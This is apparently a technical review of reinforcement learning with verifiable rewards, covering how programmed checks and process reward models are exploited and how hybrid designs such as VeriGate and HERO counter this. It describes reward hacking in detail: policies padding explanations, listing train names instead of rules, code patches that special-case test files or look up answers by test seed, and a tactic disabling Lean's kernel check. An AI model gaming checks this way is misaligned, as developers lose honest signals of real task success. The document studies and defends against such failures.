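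In more open-ended work, such as designing an experiment or arguing a legal case, experts may disagree about what the stages are and what the correct result of each is. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe proof assistants as sound and deterministic verifiers and ask what could take their place in fields that have none. None of the language-model-based research systems they examined had shown an externally validated check inside its research loop. Final answers can be hard to check too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong learned verifier mattered much more as answers became harder to verify with fixed rules.

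Yuan and colleagues tried one substitute on customer-service tasks, where no solver exists. A larger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed actions at each point, and the policy earned credit for matching them. Credit therefore depends on another model's judgement, which can be wrong or leave out good alternatives. On new tasks in retail, one of the two areas used for training, the policy succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% after training on final results alone. In telecoms, which it had not trained on, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, against 20.2% for the untrained model, but it solved fewer tasks in all three attempts (4.4% against 7.0%).

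## How programmed checks can be exploited

A stage check has no trained weights to exploit, but a model can still hack it by finding incorrect solutions that pass. Some writers conclude from the lack of trained weights that programmed rewards largely avoid hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of a deterministic verifier, and acknowledges incorrect solutions that pass as the one remaining failure. How serious this failure is depends on how often programs accept wrong work and whether training makes that work more common.

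### An exact reward for giving reasons

In most tasks, researchers can only estimate true quality with a second check that has errors of its own. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate true quality exactly. A list of access rules determines whether to allow or block a software agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for the program to work out every decision in advance.

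The policy sees a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. Its reward depends on which features it cites. A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is dropped. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The reward combines them:

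$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The program also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The team then built seven kinds of faulty check. Six are programs, and the seventh uses a language model to identify the cited features. Before any training, the team ran each check on explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score (a tie counts as half an error). They also measured the average gap between the check's score and the true reward. A check is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low.

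They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against each check for 150 steps with a simple form of GRPO. They also scored every rollout with the exact reward but didn't use those scores in training. The model had first been trained on worked examples, after which its true reward was 0.731 on 96 test requests governed by unfamiliar rules. The last column of the table shows its true reward on the same requests after training against each check, with two numbers where they did two runs.

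| Check | Flaw | Selection error | Average gap | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Tests only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
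| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Stale rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | Treats related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | May misread the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

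The exact reward raised the average to 0.871. The first run with the sufficiency check ended with an average check score of 0.940 but a true reward of 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, because a list that contains a sufficient reason remains sufficient when more features are added.

In one explanation from the end of that run, the policy wrote that an intern with no authentication, read-only scope and two earlier violations had tried to email personal data and credentials to a public website. The explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered to the decision. The sufficiency check scored it 1.00, while its true reward was 0.55 because its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1. Explanations had become slightly shorter during training, so a length limit would not have stopped the policy from padding them with irrelevant features.

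The policy trained with the outcome-only check learned almost nothing, ending with a true reward of 0.714, close to its starting value. In 137 of the 150 steps, every explanation in the group stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so there was no training signal. The two policies trained with the sufficiency check got worse. Their final true reward was on average 0.218 below that of the policies trained on the exact reward. About 0.14 of that gap was improvement they missed, and about 0.08 was a decline from where they started.

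### Why ranking matters more than the scores themselves

Late in training, the check with a missing rule scored explanations too low, by an average of 0.31 in one run and 0.38 in the other. The policy still learned about as much as it did from the exact reward, because the check usually ranked explanations correctly.

Suppose three explanations have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A check that gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0 is wrong by 0.3 each time, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so every advantage stays the same. A check that gives them 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3 is wrong only about the second, and its average error is 0.12. Yet the second explanation, whose advantage should be zero, gets the highest advantage in the group.

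Even if a check ranks work correctly, a policy can gain by producing reliably mediocre work when the check scores that work too highly, as in the earlier example of careful and sloppy proofs.

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that over-generous checks do more damage. They define damage as the shortfall in true reward compared with training on the exact reward, and fit it with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

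where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that gave any training signal. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for over-generous checks and 0.77 for over-strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, close to the actual 0.204.

The difference between the two constants depends on the adjustment for steps without a signal. The 15% noise check had nearly the same selection error as the sufficiency check and did nearly as much total damage, but over more updates. The team's later runs with different software show the difference more directly. The damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with the sufficiency check, but only 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% noise.

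The team's explanation is that an over-generous check rewards a bad habit that the policy can learn, while an over-strict one mostly withholds reward from good work. Their experiment can't fully separate this effect from the difference between random and repeated errors, because the only over-strict checks that clearly did damage were noisy ones with random errors.

The average amount by which a check overrates explanations can also be misleading. The recall-only check overrated them by only 0.052 on average, but it did more damage than the sufficiency check when the team compared the two in the later runs. The damage depends on whether the check overrates something the policy can learn to do.

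Measuring selection error before training requires no policy, so it takes little compute, but it detects only the kinds of mistake that the test explanations contain. Here one of the six kinds of explanation cited every feature, so the test could detect that the sufficiency check rewarded padding. A team that had not thought of padding might have left out such explanations and concluded that the check worked well.

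### How far the findings extend

The later runs varied the model, the numerical precision and the amount of initial training. The sufficiency check did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the 0.218 in the original runs, and the team ruled out several explanations for the difference without finding the cause.

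A policy may need to be fairly good at a task before following a bad check can make it worse. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, the damage was a negligible 0.017, but it rose to 0.087 after more initial training.

All the models had about 4 billion parameters, because training one with 8 billion ran out of memory. Several checks, including the language-model judge, had only one run in the original experiment, so the judge's good result is weak evidence about judges in general. The team also tried training on real access policies from public software projects. That task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no faulty check did measurable damage.

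On five of those real policies, which none of the models had trained on, the model that had learned to pad got the highest average score from the exact formula, 0.779, compared with about 0.74 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences could be due to chance. But the padded explanations had almost perfect recall, which made up for their low precision, so a program can calculate a formula exactly even when the formula is not quite what its designers want.

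### Random errors and repeated errors

Two other 2026 papers seem to disagree about how much a faulty check matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of rollout groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the policy's average score on correct tests stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

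A reversal changes the sign of every advantage $A$ in the group, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

If 20% of rewards are reversed at random, training still pushes in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. The policy can't exploit these reversals because no behavior makes them more likely.

The paper's title is broader than this result. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise doesn't represent a check that consistently misses the same kind of error. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's reward kept rising. This was a single run, but the pattern looks much more like hacking than noise.

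Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested blind spots by adding one fault at a time to a correct checker. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, a task where training with the correct checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
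| Accepts answers near the correct one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Rejecting correct answers only slowed learning, even when the checker rejected nearly everything at first. One model switched to Chinese to avoid the rule against English, the other learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both still learned arithmetic. Because the wrong rejections were repeated rather than random, this is better evidence than the access-rule experiment that over-strict checks do less harm.

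The two trigger words had different effects because of the behavior that accompanied them. The model opened its answer with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common ones with a positive value usually made accuracy level off early.

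Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training. A phrase like the one in the earlier example, which spreads from one rollout in 10,000, may therefore die out unless it tends to appear in good solutions.

A checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training went. A checker that allowed near misses on only one side of the correct answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed them on both sides, but training with it went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

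The difference between random and repeated errors therefore explains most of the disagreement, but random noise isn't always harmless. In the access-rule experiment, misreading 15% of features stopped the policy from improving. With ten features, this error rate corrupts about 80% of explanations, since $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$, and changes their order within a group. By contrast, 15% noise in Plesner and colleagues' main experiment leaves 85% of groups untouched. Training settings matter too. The same 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083 on a small test in an early version of the access-rule experiment, which did not limit the size of each update.

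Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest another reason why studies disagree. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At first, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on only a few problems, training made that answer less likely, because it earned nothing on the many other problems the network was trained on. When the checker accepted it on all 64, no other problems discouraged it. Wrong answers fell to 2.5% of accepted answers when each problem had its own, and averaged 16.0% when all problems shared one, though results in the shared case varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared answer took over in all ten runs.

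The model has only about 100,000 parameters and the team hasn't tested the idea on language models, but it would help explain several results. A model can more easily make a habit of exploiting a rule that accepts "python" on every problem than a mistake in one problem's answer key.

### Shortcuts that pass tests of reasoning and code

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied one that arises from an ordinary way of checking rules. A model reads descriptions of several trains, including which ones go east, and has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be correct, so the usual check applies the model's rule to the trains and compares the results with the known directions. The model can pass this check by listing the eastbound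 trains by name.

A second program can detect this by renaming every train and applying the same rule again, since a list of old names then fails while a rule about red cars still works. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each check as the reward. With the ordinary check, the scores from the two checks separated after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

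The team also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut 368 times, while models that, as far as the team knew, had not trained on verifiable rewards never did. The team describes the behaviour as specific to models trained on such rewards, but this training doesn't always produce it, since two of the three Olmo models trained this way never used the shortcut. A model could still pass the renaming check by describing each eastbound train in full detail instead of finding what the trains have in common.

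Software tests have a similar weakness, because they cover only some of the situations a program will encounter. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair real bugs and pass if the project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug. In 22.4% of 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the patches, the figure was 57.8%. One patch applied security options only for the file names used in the test.

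An earlier version of the paper gave a rate of 28.6% for the first attacker, which other papers still cite as about 28.5%. Three of the tasks in that count had passed only correct patches. The new figures are also limited, because the attacker could see part of the correct fix, which a policy in training could not. Without it, the 57.8% rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that differs from the official one also isn't necessarily wrong. If only differences in situations described in the bug report count, the rates are 8.2% and 21.8%. All the tasks came from just two software projects.

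Rajan also found wrong fixes in real training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained to imitate solutions that had passed their tests, and language-model reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 such solutions to be wrong. One wrong solution checked for the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. The review shows that some wrong solutions pass tests, but it doesn't measure how much they harm the trained model. Rajan cites a controlled comparison on simpler programming problems in which leaky tests changed the final result by only 0.20 points.

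A check of the final answer, like the one DeepSeek used for R1's mathematics questions, can reward a correct answer reached by a poor method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, estimate that between 8.2% and 44.1% of leading models' correct answers to hard science questions relied on guessing, numerical search or similar shortcuts. The estimate comes from language-model judges that agreed with experts about 75% of the time, and some of its categories are debatable. For example, one model found six consecutive primes with a given product by searching near the product's sixth root. The paper counts this as a shortcut, though multiplying the primes together proves the answer correct.

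### Finding and repairing faulty checks

A deterministic check makes the same mistake every time, so a developer who finds an error can reproduce and correct it, but a policy can also learn to exploit it. The incentive to exploit a check disappears only if the check ranks rollouts as its designers would, including the strange ones that training produces.

Training tasks can need many repairs during a run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training, even though the tasks had been audited in advance. Some tasks revealed the names of hidden tests, and others left the correct solution in the project's version history. None of these repairs required new step labels or a retrained scorer, but engineers had to keep examining rollouts to find the faults.

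Some faults are easier to find before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or automatically giving a check many unusual answers to see which it wrongly accepts. Its examples of faulty code checks include those that run only the tests the model can see and those that accept printed output as proof that a program works.

Tests added to block an exploit also need to be checked. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known bad patches. Of the new tests that ran properly, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. A language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later kept a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the bad patch failed it. This produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding model's training data.

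Programmed checks can remain exploitable even after a thorough repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, and 23 of them accepted a bad patch. Proof assistants also depend on the program around them. In a different benchmark, an attack used a custom tactic to switch off the Lean kernel's check and get a proof accepted.

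Developers can't fix every error, so it matters which ones they fix first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the one wrong answer shared by every problem led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

Another response is to add a learned reward model or a language-model judge to catch what the program misses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that the added model takes up memory and computing time throughout training, overhead that programmed checks were supposed to avoid.

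Developers have to know that something is wrong before they can repair it, and they can't see this from the reward curve. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to judge a sample of rollouts by other means. The team used such audits to calculate a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, but it works only if it outweighs the reward that the faulty check keeps giving.

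## Combining step scores with ground truth

If a policy fails every attempt at a problem, even a perfect program for checking final answers gives every rollout 0. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so the policy learns nothing from these attempts. A PRM can still score some failed rollouts above others, which is the main reason to keep one when a program can check the answers.

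### How often GRPO learns nothing

Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout is right. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, the chance that they all get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard problem with $p = 0.05$ and groups of 8, the chance that all are right is negligible and the chance that all are wrong is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about two groups in three produce no update. With $p = 0.5$, fewer than 1% of groups produce no update.

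One right answer in a group of rollouts restores most of the training signal. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the strength of a prompt's update under right-or-wrong rewards is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are right. For eight rollouts, that is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.5, the maximum, with four. Sampling more rollouts makes a right answer more likely, but it helps much less when right answers are very rare. If each rollout has probability $p$ of being right, about 4% of groups of 64 would be all wrong at $p = 0.05$, compared with 94% at $p = 0.001$.

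*VeriGate* measured the share of training prompts on which small Qwen models earned no reward, before and after one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary GRPO. DAPO-MATH is a harder dataset than MATH.

| Policy | Prompts | Before (%) | After one epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6 | 39.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9 | 78.2 |
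| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2 | 77.5 |

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found a similar pattern with 16 rollouts per prompt. Early in training, nearly 45% of groups had no correct rollouts, and about 35% still had none at the end.

Some of these groups may contain correct reasoning. *VeriGate* limited the smaller model to 512 tokens per solution, which can cut off a correct one, and checked answers with the math-verify library. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested that library on 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify, and it accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers. MATH answers are mostly simpler, but where the token limit or the checker is the problem, fixing it is cheaper than running a PRM.

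Other methods deal with uninformative groups without a PRM. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including DAPO, which resamples when a group's rewards are all the same, and GRESO, which skips prompts it predicts will be uninformative. Both save computation, but the policy learns nothing about how to solve a skipped problem.

### How VeriGate uses a PRM

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every rollout in a group is wrong. If only some are right, it uses ordinary GRPO with the program's verdicts. If all are right, it gives the group no training signal because the policy has already solved the problem.

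For an all-wrong group, the method adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the rollout. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, then step $j$ gets

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k} \qquad\qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over all the steps in the group. Every token in a step shares its advantage $A_{i,j}$. The idea is to reward a step for what it leads to, since a step can look good on its own and go nowhere.

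Unlike *DeepSeekMath*, *VeriGate* adds the step scores before normalising them, so any positive score raises the total. Suppose a group has two failed rollouts, one with two steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 and one with six steps that it scores at 0.5. The first step of the short rollout gets an advantage of +0.19, while the first step of the long one gets +1.70, although its steps scored lower. The last step gets −0.95 in the short rollout and −1.45 in the long one. Within these groups, the rule favours openings that lead to many more steps and discourages finishing.

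### What VeriGate gained

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on MATH for 800 to 900 steps, with 8 rollouts per prompt, no KL penalty and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results. "PRM product" means that the reward for the whole solution is the product of its step scores.

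| Training signal for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, answers only | 26.6 |
| PRM product alone | 10.0 |
| PRM product, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate matters more than how VeriGate divides credit among steps. Adding the gate to the PRM product, a crude reward, raised the average by almost 17 points, to within about a point of the full method. Removing the gate from VeriGate left the policy worse than one trained without a PRM.

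On the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO and 40.9% for the PRM product alone. Its gains over GRPO are 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12% by averaging relative improvements across benchmarks. For the larger model, solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% improvement on that benchmark and accounts for about 8 of the 12 percent.

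Most of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC, a set of contest problems on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. On the other five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO that needs no PRM, averages 28.8% and VeriGate averages 27.8%.

The test conditions may also have lowered the models' scores. The larger VeriGate model scored 62.3% on 500 MATH problems after training. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) reports 75.7% for the same model on the same benchmark before any training. The two teams sampled answers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large makes it hard to know whether VeriGate would help a model performing normally.

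A separate experiment trained only on the 2,969 MATH prompts that still yielded no reward after an epoch of GRPO. The smaller model averaged 14.9% after GRPO, 23.4% with the PRM product and 24.7% with VeriGate. PRM scores clearly helped here, but without the untrained model's results it is unclear how much they improved the policy and how much they only prevented damage. It is also unclear why the PRM product, which ruined training on all of MATH, worked so well on its hardest prompts.

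### Whether VeriGate resists hacking

*VeriGate* supports its claim of robustness with a proof. Suppose the policy learns a style that changes every cumulated reward for a prompt from $c$ to $ac + b$, with $a$ positive and both constants the same for all rollouts and steps. The mean becomes $a\bar{c} + b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma(c)$, so

$$\frac{(ac + b) - (a\bar{c} + b)}{a\,\sigma(c)} = \frac{c - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

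The advantages stay the same, and the policy gains nothing from the style.

The proof is correct, but it covers a case that rarely arises while a policy is learning a trick, because at first only some rollouts contain the trick. If one rollout in eight uses a phrase that raises its score, and all eight are otherwise equal one-step answers, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.6, however small the increase. The incentive disappears only once every rollout in a group uses the phrase, and training on such groups doesn't discourage the phrase either.

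The proof can also fail to cover a trick that all the rollouts share. If a style raises every step's score by 0.1, the cumulative reward at the start of a solution rises by 1 for a ten-step solution but only 0.2 for a two-step one, which gives the longer solution an advantage.

GRPO's normalisation also protected the PRM product against shared shifts and rescalings, but the smaller model still collapsed. The gate is therefore a better explanation for VeriGate's stability than the proof.

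But the gate uses the PRM on the prompts where its scores are least trustworthy. *VeriGate* compared the PRM's scores for right and wrong solutions and found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems. On harder collections, especially DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions got low scores. Liu and colleagues report the same weakness in the wider literature, where reward models often become less accurate when question difficulty changes.

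This comparison doesn't show how well the PRM works in VeriGate. An all-wrong group usually has no correct solutions to underrate, so the PRM has to rank failed attempts by how much progress they made, which the test did not measure. In addition, the main runs trained on MATH, where the PRM was most accurate. On DAPO-MATH, it would have supplied the signal for about four prompts in five.

The best evidence that VeriGate reduced hacking comes from scoring the trained policies' answers with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which was not used in training.

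| Policy trained with | Training PRM's score | Second PRM's score | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM product | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the product had overfit to one particular PRM, much more than VeriGate's policy had. Yet both policies solved almost none of these problems. The second PRM's higher score for VeriGate's policy may reflect better partial reasoning, but that policy did not produce more correct answers.

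### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer passes

The opposite design uses a learned score only after a program has accepted the answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about a programming problem and then write the code. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + R_{\text{tests}} \cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

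where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for the correct format, $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 only if the code passes every test, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is a learned score between 0 and 1. If both follow the format, a passing program earns at least 2 and a failing one earns 1, however persuasive its reasoning. The scorer rates the reasoning as a whole, so it is an outcome reward model, not a PRM.

To train the scorer, the team had a larger model write a line of reasoning, then improve it and deliberately damage it. The scorer learned to prefer the better version in each pair. On 187 pairs of good and bad reasoning, it chose correctly 58.3% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

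Even so, the method raised average accuracy on code benchmarks. In the paper's first version, accuracy was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with the tests alone and 57.4% with the reasoning score. Outputs were also shorter than under GRPO, at 324 tokens rather than 427 on easy problems, so the policy did not gain the extra reward by padding. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, both methods scored 9.7%. This would be expected if most groups on those problems fail completely, because the design gives no reward for reasoning that leads to failing code.

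It is less clear that better reasoning produced the gain. Fan, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge about 33,000 solutions, and it found flawed reasoning in 62% of those that passed their tests and 66% of those that failed. The difference is small, though statistically significant because the sample is large.

The policy can still exploit the scorer on problems it always solves, because every rollout passes and only the reasoning scores differ. GRPO rescales even a difference of 0.02 into full-sized advantages, which could teach the policy to write in whatever style scores highest. The harm should be limited, because a style that makes the code fail loses far more reward than the bonus adds.

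The reward also depends on the tests, so code that passes by a trick earns the same base reward as a real solution and can earn the bonus too. A learned score offers some protection if it can cancel the whole reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a checking program's score by one from a discriminator, a network that rates how closely an answer resembles human demonstrations. On a task where the policy could easily fool the program, the discriminator detected the hacked solutions and reduced their reward to zero. Adding the two scores instead left those solutions with a positive reward.

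Two experiments tested weaker gates. Fan, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, so that partly working code also earned a bonus. The policy did worse throughout the first 500 training steps. Tu and colleagues compared gates on mathematics problems, using a language-model judge to score the reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% when wrong answers earned nothing, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. The test set has only 46 problems, so the strictest gate led by just two or three problems. The judge also decided whether proofs were correct, so a policy that exploited the judge's errors could get wrong proofs past the gate as well as earn the reasoning bonus.

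A strict gate also brings back the problem of groups without a signal. Verma recommends such gates to counter hacking, but warns that a gate that almost never opens can't shape what the model learns. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

### Keeping right and wrong answers in separate bands

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, rescales learned scores separately for right and wrong answers. Within a group, the wrong answers' scores are rescaled to between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and the right answers' scores to between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the best wrong answer scores 0.05 and the worst right one 0.95. The scorer, again an outcome reward model, can reorder answers within each range but can't rank a wrong answer above a right one.

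A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with this reward, against 58.3% with the program alone and 56.4% with the scorer alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. In a test that ranked only the wrong answers and gave every right answer the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4%. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter scorer with one ten times larger added only 0.8 points and lowered accuracy on hard-to-verify answers.

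Narrow bands protect training only when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If every answer is wrong, standard GRPO rescales the rewards so that a band 0.1 wide has as much influence as a band 1 wide. HERO then has the same weakness as VeriGate.

### Known answers for a minority of problems

A third way to use ground truth is to supply answers for some problems and rely on the PRM for the rest. Cheng and colleagues did this in PURE, where known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable at the standard weighting. Each training step used 64 problems with 8 rollouts per problem, so the program checked only about 51 of the 512 rollouts.

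This works because a policy uses the same parameters on every problem. If it starts replying "Thank you." everywhere, the program gives that reply no reward on the checked problems, and the resulting updates discourage it on the others too. The protection is weaker for a trick that appears only on unchecked problems. PURE chose the checked problems at random, so they resembled the rest. In practice, the problems without answers are often of a different kind, such as proofs, and a policy could learn a trick for proofs that checking numerical answers would not expose.

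The answer check must also have enough weight relative to the PRM's scores, since one of PURE's collapses followed a doubling of those scores. *VeriGate* tested adding the program's verdict to every step score on every prompt, but larger weights did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Retraining and running costs

The need for retraining depends on how much of the learning signal comes from the learned scorer. The table shows what distinguishes the rollouts in each kind of group.

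| Design | All wrong | Mixed | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answers only | Nothing | Program | Nothing |
| VeriGate | PRM | Program | Nothing |
| Posterior-GRPO | Format only | Program, with the scorer ranking passing answers | Scorer |
| HERO | Scorer | Program, with the scorer ranking answers within each band | Scorer |
| PURE, problems with answers | PRM | Program and PRM | PRM |
| PURE, problems without answers | PRM | PRM | PRM |

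All four combined designs kept the scorer fixed in these experiments, which ran for at most 1,600 steps. This shows that they can work without retraining the scorer over short runs. But Cheng and colleagues call alternating between PRM and policy training essential for further progress, and both *VeriGate* and *Posterior-GRPO* suggest updating the scorer as future work.

VeriGate's PRM would probably need retraining less often than one used on every prompt, but retraining it would be harder. Monte Carlo labels can distinguish good steps from bad ones only if some continuations succeed, and few do on the prompts where VeriGate uses its PRM. At a success rate of 5%, eight continuations would all fail about two times in three, giving good and bad steps the same label of 0. Developers would need a stronger model to write the continuations, or people to label the steps.

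PURE has a different difficulty, because no program can grade continuations for the 90% of problems without known answers. *Posterior-GRPO*'s scorer is easier to retrain because its training pairs need only two rewritten versions of each line of reasoning, although the model that writes them must be able to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

Parameter counts give a rough estimate of the compute that PRM scoring adds. Passing a token through a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Sampling and training a 7-billion-parameter policy therefore takes about 56 billion operations per token, and scoring with a PRM of the same size takes 14 billion. Scoring every rollout, as PURE does, adds about 25%. VeriGate scores only the all-wrong groups, about 42% of MATH prompts at the start of training, which adds about 10%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter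 policy with the same PRM, the increase is about 53%.

The effect on running time should be smaller, because generating text is slower than its operation count suggests. *Posterior-GRPO* needs to score only passing solutions, so it does more scoring as the policy improves, while VeriGate does less. Even with the gates, the scorer must stay in memory or be loaded when required, since any batch may contain a group that needs it.
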